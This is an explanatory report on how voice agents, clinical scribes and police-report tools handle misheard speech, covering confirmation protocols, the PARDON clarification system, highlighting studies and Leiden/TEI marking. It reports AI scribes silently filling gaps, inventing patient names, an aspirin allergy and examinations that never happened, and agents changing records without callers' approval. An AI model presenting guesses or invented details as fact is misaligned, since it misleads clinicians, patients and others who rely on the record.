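In the three-value calls that Ray and Barres tested, 75% of the individual values were right. If errors were independent, 42% of calls would have had none. The actual figure was 53%, so errors tended to occur in the same calls. Still, nearly half of the calls left at least one wrong value in the record.

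Agents did better when the system checked each value before moving on. With the fixed protocol, agents that submitted all the values together completed 64% of the two- and three-value tasks. When the system validated each value and let the agent retry after an error, they completed 82%. The share of individual values that were correct rose from 78% to 86%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of validation from that of retrying.

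Validating a value requires something to compare it with. A hospital can reject a patient number that isn't in its records, and many codes include a check digit that exposes most mistakes. A new patient's email address has neither safeguard. The system can detect a missing "@" but not an "m" where the caller said "n", so the agent still has to read the address back.

### Ask before acting, not before every lookup

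An agent that questions every detail would be tiresome. The judging instructions in EVA-Bench suggest a sensible limit. Agents must clear up any ambiguity before an action that changes a record or can't be undone, such as cancelling a booking. With a simple lookup, they need to do so only if the lookup fails. If an agent isn't sure whether a caller said "Kim" or "Kin", it can search for "Kim" first and ask only if it finds nobody.

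A lookup can also succeed with the wrong name, because there may be a real Kim in the database. The agent should therefore confirm whose record it has before changing it.

The instructions also treat skipping a read-back as a minor fault if the agent submits the value as transcribed, but as a serious one if the caller has already rejected a read-back or the transcript contains two versions of the value. Both are signs of a mishearing. A program can check for these signs without confidence scores and block the action until the caller confirms the value.

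Bogavelli and colleagues ran 12 systems five times on each of 213 scenarios about airline bookings, healthcare staff and IT support. On faithfulness, which includes this rule and four others, 56.4% of conversations passed. Minor breaches don't cause a fail, so more conversations had at least one policy breach (61%) than failed. Common breaches included changing a record without the caller's explicit approval.

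For systems with a separate recogniser, the faithfulness score does not count mishearings. If the caller says "Kin" and the recogniser transcribes it as "Kim", an agent that acts on "Kim" is still faithful to its input. Instead, the mishearing affects task completion, a score that compares the final database with the correct one. Across the seven such systems, task completion correlated closely with how accurately the recogniser transcribed names, codes and dates (r = 0.93). Systems that got fewer than 70% of these right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

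Asking a question also adds a way to fail, because the agent has to handle the answer. In five of those seven systems, more than half of the calls that timed out did so after the caller said fewer than five words, often something like "Yes, that's correct", and the agent never replied. Among the systems that handled short answers, most timeouts came after the caller spelled something out. Before adding a read-back, a team should check that its agent responds to a plain "yes" and waits while the caller spells.

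### Finding the words worth repeating

A meeting or a long dictation has no list of fields to confirm, so the system has to decide which words to ask about while the person is still talking. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, October 2026) introduced a system for this called PARDON, which is unrelated to the study by Huang and colleagues.

PARDON learns which words would be transcribed differently if the speaker repeated them in clearer audio, whereas most error detectors learn which words are wrong. Its training recordings are of meetings and dinner parties in which each speaker wore a microphone while another microphone recorded from a distance. The same recogniser transcribes both recordings. If the distant version has "fifty" and the close one has "fifteen", the word gets an error label because it is worth repeating. If both have "there" for "their", the word gets no error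 label because clearer audio doesn't help. When the two transcripts can line up in several ways, for instance because one of two identical words is missing, the label is divided among the possible positions according to their probability.

A small neural network, the scorer, learns to predict these labels from the distant recording and the recogniser's internal state. For each word fragment it estimates e, the probability of an error that a repetition would fix; d, the probability that such an error is a gap where words are missing; and ℓ, the number of missing words. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix is

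m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

With e = 0.6, d = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, this is 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.2. A word's m is the highest m among its fragments.

Asking about single words would interrupt people constantly, so PARDON groups neighbouring words into spans. It assigns one cost to each repeated word and another to each interruption. As each word arrives, the program adds its m to a running total and subtracts the cost of repeating it, but never lets the total fall below zero. Here is an invented example with a cost of 0.4 per word and 0.5 per interruption:

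| Word | Expected errors fixed (m) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| give | 0.1 | 0 |
| fifteen | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| milligrams | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| at | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| night | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The total first rises above zero at "fifteen" and peaks at "milligrams", so those two words form the span. PARDON waits until the total has fallen from its peak by at least the penalty for interrupting, which happens at "night". This keeps it from interrupting while the sound is still bad. It then asks, "I didn't catch what you said between 'give' and 'at night'. Could you repeat it?"

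The recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model uses it to write a replacement for the span. The program leaves every other word as it was, so the model can't alter anything the speaker was not asked about. In one meeting, the recogniser wrote "We have the number buttons, I guess". After the speaker repeated it, the model changed this to "Leave out the number buttons, I guess", which reverses the meaning.

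The limit doesn't protect the span itself. In another case, PARDON asked about a correctly transcribed "menu", the speaker repeated "menu", and the corrector deleted the word.

Parashar and colleagues compared the scorer with five other methods. The table gives the share of errors each method found at a threshold where 70% of the flagged word fragments were real errors.

| Recordings | PARDON | Best other method |
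|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 (meetings) | 39.4% | 25.9% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| DiPCo (dinner parties) | 10.0% | 11.0% |

PARDON found up to 52% more errors than the best alternative, but at this threshold it missed more than half of the errors in every collection. It probably did poorly on DiPCo because it had less than an hour of training speech. A scorer trained on the much larger CHiME-6 collection found 24.4% of the errors in DiPCo.

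Asking the speaker reduced WER by up to 24%. On AMI, which started with a WER of 30%, the reduction was 23% with synthetic replies and 16% when the reply came from the speaker's own close microphone. On CHiME-6, which started at 64%, the reductions were 18% and 13%. No real person answered a question in any of these tests. A real speaker might rephrase the sentence, correct only part of it or forget the exact words.

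The number of interruptions is a bigger obstacle. Parashar and colleagues measured the burden on speakers as interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word per minute. The AMI reductions came with a burden of about 6. With spans of one to six words, that is an interruption every 10 to 13 seconds, which is too often for a meeting. A language model that corrected the transcript from the recogniser's five best candidates, without asking anyone, reduced WER by 6% on AMI. PARDON had to interrupt about every half minute to beat that.

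PARDON treats all errors as equally harmful, so it may ask about "the" as readily as about a dose. A hospital could instead multiply each word's m by the harm an error would do. This should concentrate the questions on numbers and negations, where errors are especially likely to spoil a tool call. Nobody seems to have tested this with PARDON.

### Callers whom the system hears badly

One objection is that asking burdens some speakers more than others. Recognisers make more errors with accents that are rare in their training data, so speakers with those accents would have to repeat themselves more. Parashar and colleagues raise this concern about their own system and say they have not measured the effect.

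Agents may also ask these speakers too little. Ray and Barres gave their simulated callers five voices. Without the fixed protocol, the gap in success between an agent's best and worst voice was 27 points for GPT with very high reasoning, 28 for Gemini and 15 for Grok. All three agents checked more often when a value was difficult or unfamiliar, but none checked more for the voice on which it did worst. There were few calls per voice, and only Gemini's differences across the five voices were statistically reliable. The voices were also synthetic, so they can't stand in for groups of real people.

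Peng and colleagues found a similar weakness. On clear recordings, their detector for unknown words caught 70% of the errors in financial speech but only 48% of those in accented English.

A system can ask one caller more questions than another and still miss more errors in that caller's transcript. Suppose the recogniser gets 5 words in 100 wrong for one caller, and the system detects 70% of those errors. It queries 3.5 words and misses 1.5. For a second caller, the recogniser gets 15 words in 100 wrong and the system detects 48% of them, so it queries 7.2 and misses 7.8. The second caller answers about twice as many questions but has about five times as many undetected errors. Asking that caller fewer questions to reduce the burden would leave even more errors in the record.

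A fixed protocol for the critical fields avoids part of this problem, because every caller gets the same checks whether or not the agent notices doubt. The choice of recogniser matters too. When Bogavelli and colleagues switched to a French-accented voice, task completion fell by an average of 10 points in systems with a separate recogniser, while none of the three direct-audio systems had a significant drop in accuracy. The test used only one such voice, so a team would have to repeat the comparison with its own callers.

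For each group of callers, the team should record how many questions the agent asks, how long the call takes and how many values are still wrong when it ends. Counting only the questions would make an agent that never asks look the fairest. If a value is still in doubt after two attempts, the agent should pass the call to a person, because a third would put the same voice through the same recogniser.

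## Showing readers what was guessed

When the speaker is no longer available to ask, the reader is the last check on a pipeline's output. Hospitals depend on this check when they use AI medical scribes, which listen to a patient's visit and draft the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. If the scribe guessed a word and didn't mark it, the clinician has to notice the guess unaided.

### Whether clinicians catch unmarked errors

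Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It is less clear how well busy clinicians catch errors in a scribe's fluent draft.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in California in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. In 337 drafts (94.7%), they found no error that posed a risk of serious harm. The other 19 contained errors such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The physicians were judging their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, so they may have missed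 some errors, and the true share of safe drafts may be lower.

The amount of editing varied widely, with one physician changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with individual figures, 143 had no edits. The unedited notes don't prove that anyone was careless, because 68% of the checked drafts had a perfect score and may have needed no changes. Heavy editing doesn't prove that a physician checked for errors, because the 30 clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they also edit to meet billing and documentation rules. A hospital therefore can't tell from editing rates whether anyone checked the dose.

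Missing information is probably harder to notice than wrong information. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts from 11 real visits. Medical residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts, and 88 of the errors were omissions. Biro points out that a clinician has to remember what was said to notice an omission, whereas a wrong word appears in the draft.

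A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't rely on memory to correct mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, because the clinician never had the correct information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, ten in interpreting the patient's words and ten in interpreting the clinician's. One scribe carried 11 mistakes into the note, eight from the patient's side and three from the clinician's. The other carried 12, ten from the patient's side and two from the clinician's. The scribes passed on fewer of the mistakes from the clinician's side, presumably because the recording also contained the clinician's original words.

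Hospitals also can't rely on clinicians to report the errors they find. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that physicians at a large US hospital system sent through the scribe's app. Physicians sent 467 comments across 50,123 visits, fewer than one per hundred visits. Only 55 of the 470 physicians sent any, and one of them sent 151. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, 72 of the remaining 390 concerned medication, including wrong drug names and doses. The comments show that errors occur in real use but not how often, because they leave out errors that physicians missed or fixed without commenting.

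### Mishearing and faulty summaries

An error in a note can come from speech recognition or from the language model that writes the summary. The source matters when marking possible errors, because a recogniser's confidence score may reveal a misheard word but not a bad summary of a perfect transcript.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives two examples of mishearing from a Dutch clinic. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), which any reader would question. It also turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into "patient rapporteert geen lol" (patient reports no fun), which a reader might take as a sign of low mood. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews describes a faulty inference. A patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian.

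Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which wrote 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each finding. The panel upheld 618 findings, covering roughly 265 separate errors, in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample.

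The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the panel was. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 28%, but when one of the models had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 97%. The examples are therefore more informative than the overall rate.

One of the products, Scribe A, worked from written transcripts, so none of its errors can come from mishearing, yet 21.3% of its notes contained errors. It often left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated, and in one consultation it recorded that a thumb splint was applied, although the clinician had immediately corrected this to a wrist brace. Scribes B and C worked from audio, and 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes contained errors. These are different products from Scribe A, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mishearing. But some of B and C's errors look like silent repairs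 of misheard words. Scribe C, for example, changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, a common antihistamine.

The scribes also filled gaps in the recordings. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a cancer drug. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Fox and colleagues found about 49 separate errors in which a scribe invented a patient's name or sex, but they didn't count how often a scribe left such a gap unfilled. A hospital system that supplies the patient's details would prevent many of these errors. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%, which still includes the note with the false allergy.

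The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes similar errors in tests on two simulated recordings. Of the 20 scribes the province approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed and 9 invented information. The report doesn't separate misheard drugs from badly summarised ones. According to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments. But health professionals can now buy the approved products, and the software didn't have to make them confirm that they had checked each note. Even if it did, they would still have to find the wrong drug themselves.

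### What highlighting achieves

One way to help is to highlight the words that the recogniser was unsure of. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) first measured how well confidence scores from nine speech recognisers picked out errors in 90 English recordings. For each transcript, they used the threshold that worked best, which nobody could know in practice. Even so, only 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags covered 36–64% of the wrong words.

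The figures for Whisper were 48% and 54%. If a transcript had 30 wrong words, Whisper's scores would flag about 34 words, 16 of them wrong and 18 right, and leave the other 14 wrong words unmarked. Highlighting also can't reveal words that the recogniser dropped.

In the second step, 36 native German speakers corrected three transcripts with a word error rate of about 6%. Each person worked once without highlighting, once with about 4% of the words underlined, and once with 13–21% underlined. They had to edit while the recording played and couldn't replay it. Their corrections reduced the error rate by 47% without highlighting, 48% with light highlighting and 45% with heavy highlighting. These differences could easily be due to chance. Ten participants said the highlighting was irritating, and seven said they ignored it after a while.

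Because everyone had the same amount of time, the experiment can't show whether highlighting helps people work faster. Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier study of voicemail transcripts in which highlighting slightly improved accuracy but didn't change editing speed.

Highlighting may also make readers check unmarked text less carefully. With the lighter version, the odds that a participant changed a wrong word were 2.64 times as high if the word was underlined. Suppose that half of the wrong words were underlined and that participants changed 48% of all wrong words. They would then have changed about 60% of the underlined errors and 36% of the others. If they would have changed 47% of both kinds without highlighting, the underlining only shifted their attention from one set of errors to the other.

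The experiment doesn't prove that this happened, because low-confidence words may look odder and be easier to spot anyway. Settling the question would require comparing the same errors with and without marks. But Kuhn and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which marks drew people's attention towards some errors and away from others.

Research on code written by language models suggests marking the parts that people are likely to edit. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), highlighting those parts helped programmers, while highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned low probability was often no better than highlighting nothing. The programmers still struggled with the idea that unmarked code could be wrong, and they preferred not to see a suggestion at all if it would have needed many highlights.

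A low confidence score alone is therefore a poor reason to interrupt a reader, because the doubtful word may not matter. Marking doubtful doses, names and negations should be more useful, though none of these experiments tested such marks on a form with a few critical fields. Since people can overlook or ignore a mark, a dose needs a stronger safeguard, such as a field the reader must confirm or correct before signing.

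A team can test its own display by planting plausible errors, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", in drafts of invented visits. Some readers get the drafts with marks, and others the same drafts without them. The team counts the errors each group catches, separately for marked and unmarked words, and records how long the work takes. To detect an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, it needs about 170 chances to catch an error under each display, and more if the same few people do all the reading.

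### Marks that scholars already use

Editors of damaged texts have long needed to show which letters they could read and which they supplied. In 1931, scholars of inscriptions and papyri met in Leiden and agreed on a common set of marks for this. The following examples apply these marks, known as the Leiden conventions, to a stained, typed medical order.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| fifṭỵ | The dots show that the traces of "ty" are too damaged to identify without the context |
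| fif[ty] | The letters "ty" are lost, and the editor restored them |
| fif[..] | About two letters are lost, and the editor has not restored them |
| mil⟨l⟩igrams | The writer left out an "l", and the editor added it |
| milli{lli}grams | The writer repeated "lli", and the editor regards the letters in braces as a mistake |

The conventions preserve the evidence for a guess as well as the doubt about it. If two letters are missing after "fif", the word could be "fifty" but not "fifteen", which would need four. A reader who sees only "fifty" can't check this.

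The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) publishes guidelines for recording similar distinctions in computer files. An editor wraps the text in named tags:

- `unclear` is for a word that the editor could partly read or hear but isn't sure of.
- `supplied` is for text that the editor added, for example because a stain hides the original.
- `sic` is for text that looks wrong but that the editor copied as it stands.
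- `corr` is for the editor's correction of such text.

A silent repair hides which of these applies. For example, the Canadian inquiry report clearly prints "theme" where the sense requires "them". A document reader that corrects this should record both words:

```xml
<choice><sic>theme</sic><corr>them</corr></choice>
```

The `choice` tag groups different versions of the same piece of text, so a reader can see the page's wording and reject the correction. The `unclear` tag would be wrong here because nobody doubts what is on the page.

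The dictated drug order is different. The recogniser preferred "fifteen" but was unsure, and the corrector changed it to "fifty". This version keeps both readings:

```xml
give
<choice>
  <unclear cert="medium" resp="#recogniser">fifteen</unclear>
  <unclear cert="low" resp="#corrector">fifty</unclear>
</choice>
milligrams at night
```

The `cert` attribute gives the level of certainty, and `resp` gives the source of each reading. Tagging "fifteen" as `sic` and "fifty" as `corr` would imply that the doctor had definitely said "fifteen" and had made a mistake. If an alarm had covered the dose completely and the model had filled it in from context, the right tag would be `supplied`:

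```xml
give <supplied reason="inaudible" resp="#corrector">fifty</supplied> milligrams at night
```

A historian can work with a restored word like this, but a nurse needs to see that the dose is missing.

Ordinary code can add the tags by comparing each final value with the raw reading in its field record. Some models can learn to report unreadable characters, but a team shouldn't depend on that alone.

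The tags don't have to appear on the screen. Few nurses know what a dot under a letter means, and people who use screen readers may miss a coloured underline. A short phrase such as "dose unclear in recording" works for both groups.

### Keeping the draft and the source

A mark on guessed text is most useful if the reader can check the original, which may not be kept. Axon, a US maker of body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes the narrative of a police report from a transcript of the camera's audio. In July 2025 EFF, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One kept none of its drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was intentional, to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for customers. Once an officer had pasted the text into a report, nobody could establish which words came from the program.

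California then passed a law, SB 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Police1. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) lists its main requirements for a report that an officer writes partly or fully with AI:

- The report has to disclose this and name the program.
- The officer has to sign it to confirm that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency has to keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
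- The agency has to keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

Utah's SB 180, as EFF describes it, requires a disclaimer and a certificate that the officer checked the report for accuracy.

Draft One can now keep the first draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the feature is off by default, so a police department in California has to switch it on. Another setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the footage it was based on. A department that keeps reports longer than footage would break the California rule if it used that setting, and the guide advises such departments to leave it off. The program doesn't save edited versions of a draft, or the notes that an officer speaks or types to help produce it.

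A first draft lets a lawyer see what the officer changed, but it can't show what the software changed before that. Suppose a witness says "I didn't see him" and the transcript has "I did see him". The draft states that the witness saw the man, and the officer signs it without noticing. The draft and the final report match, and only the recording shows the error. SB 524 requires the agency to identify the footage. Its listed requirements don't include keeping the transcript or linking each sentence to a moment in the recording, so a lawyer might have to listen to an hour of audio to find one wrong word.

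Draft One displays the footage and its transcript next to the draft, which makes checking easier. But according to Axon's guide, people in new user roles can read transcripts and use Draft One but can't play recordings by default. They could compare the draft with the transcript, but they couldn't check the transcript itself for errors against the recording.

The program's other safeguards vary in value. When the audio lacks a necessary detail, Draft One can insert a bracketed placeholder, which blocks submission until the officer deals with it. This is much safer than a plausible guess. A department can also have the program plant absurd sentences that the officer has to remove, such as one about a spy ring of "highly trained squirrels". These show whether someone skimmed the text, but an officer who spots them may still miss "did" written for "didn't". A third option requires officers to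 change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts, so an officer can meet the target without checking any facts. Officers also have to alter drafts that were already correct.

A team should therefore keep the source recording or image, the raw transcript, the language model's first draft, the later edits, and the final version for any pipeline whose output people may later dispute. Each statement should link to the few seconds of audio or the part of the page that supports it. A doctor who clicked on the false aspirin allergy would hear that the patient's answer was inaudible. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested also described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls. Nothing in the recordings could support those findings, so a program that required a link for every statement could have withheld them.

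A link can only be attached to something in the note, so links can't reveal omissions. To help find omissions, the program could list any drug, allergy or diagnosis in the transcript that no statement in the note links to. This might have caught the diagnoses that Scribe A dropped, but the scribe studies above didn't test it.

Keeping recordings puts patients' privacy at risk because they contain intimate conversations. A hospital has to decide how long someone may need to check a note, tell patients how long it will keep the audio, and restrict access in the meantime. If it can't keep whole recordings, it could keep short clips covering doses, allergies and other critical details.

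### A display rule for each kind of value

A pipeline can show a value plainly, mark it, offer alternatives or leave it blank. It should show a value plainly only if the evidence is good enough to release it without review. The table shows how to display each kind of value when the evidence is weaker than that.

| Kind of value | Doubtful, or changed by a model | No usable evidence |
|---|---|---|
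| Ordinary wording | Show the likeliest word, and keep the raw reading in the record | Mark the gap |
| Name of a person or place | Mark it, with the raw reading beside it | Leave blank |
| Dose, drug, amount or identifier | Offer the alternatives, and block signing until someone chooses | Leave blank, and block signing |
| Negation | Offer both versions of the statement, and block signing until someone chooses | Leave the statement out, and mark the gap |
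| Allergy | Offer the alternatives, and block signing until someone chooses | Write "not established", never "none" |
| Apparent mistake in the source | Show the original, and mark the suggested correction | Does not apply |
| Date or fact that the model inferred | Mark it as inferred, and quote the words behind it | Leave out |
| Result from a tool | Mark it with the reason for doubt, such as the date of an old measurement | Leave blank, and block any action that needs it |

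For the drug order, the screen would show "give **fifteen or fifty?** milligrams at night" with a button that plays the recording of the dose. It shouldn't preselect either number, because a hurried nurse might accept it without checking. If the dose is still unclear from the clip, someone has to call the doctor. If an alarm covered the word, the screen would show "give **[dose inaudible]** milligrams at night", even if the model gave fifty a high probability because patients usually take that dose.

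Dates need similar care. If a patient says the pain "started yesterday", the note can give "yesterday (9 August, calculated from the visit date)". A reader who knows the visit was on another day can then see where the error came from.

The rule for ordinary wording is too loose for a court transcript or a scholarly edition, which needs a mark on every changed word.

Blocking a signature takes the reader's time, so a team should reserve it for values that could cause serious harm if wrong. If people have to settle 30 fields in every note, they will probably start choosing without listening to the recording. A draft with that many doubtful fields should go back for a better recording or a human transcription before anyone signs it.
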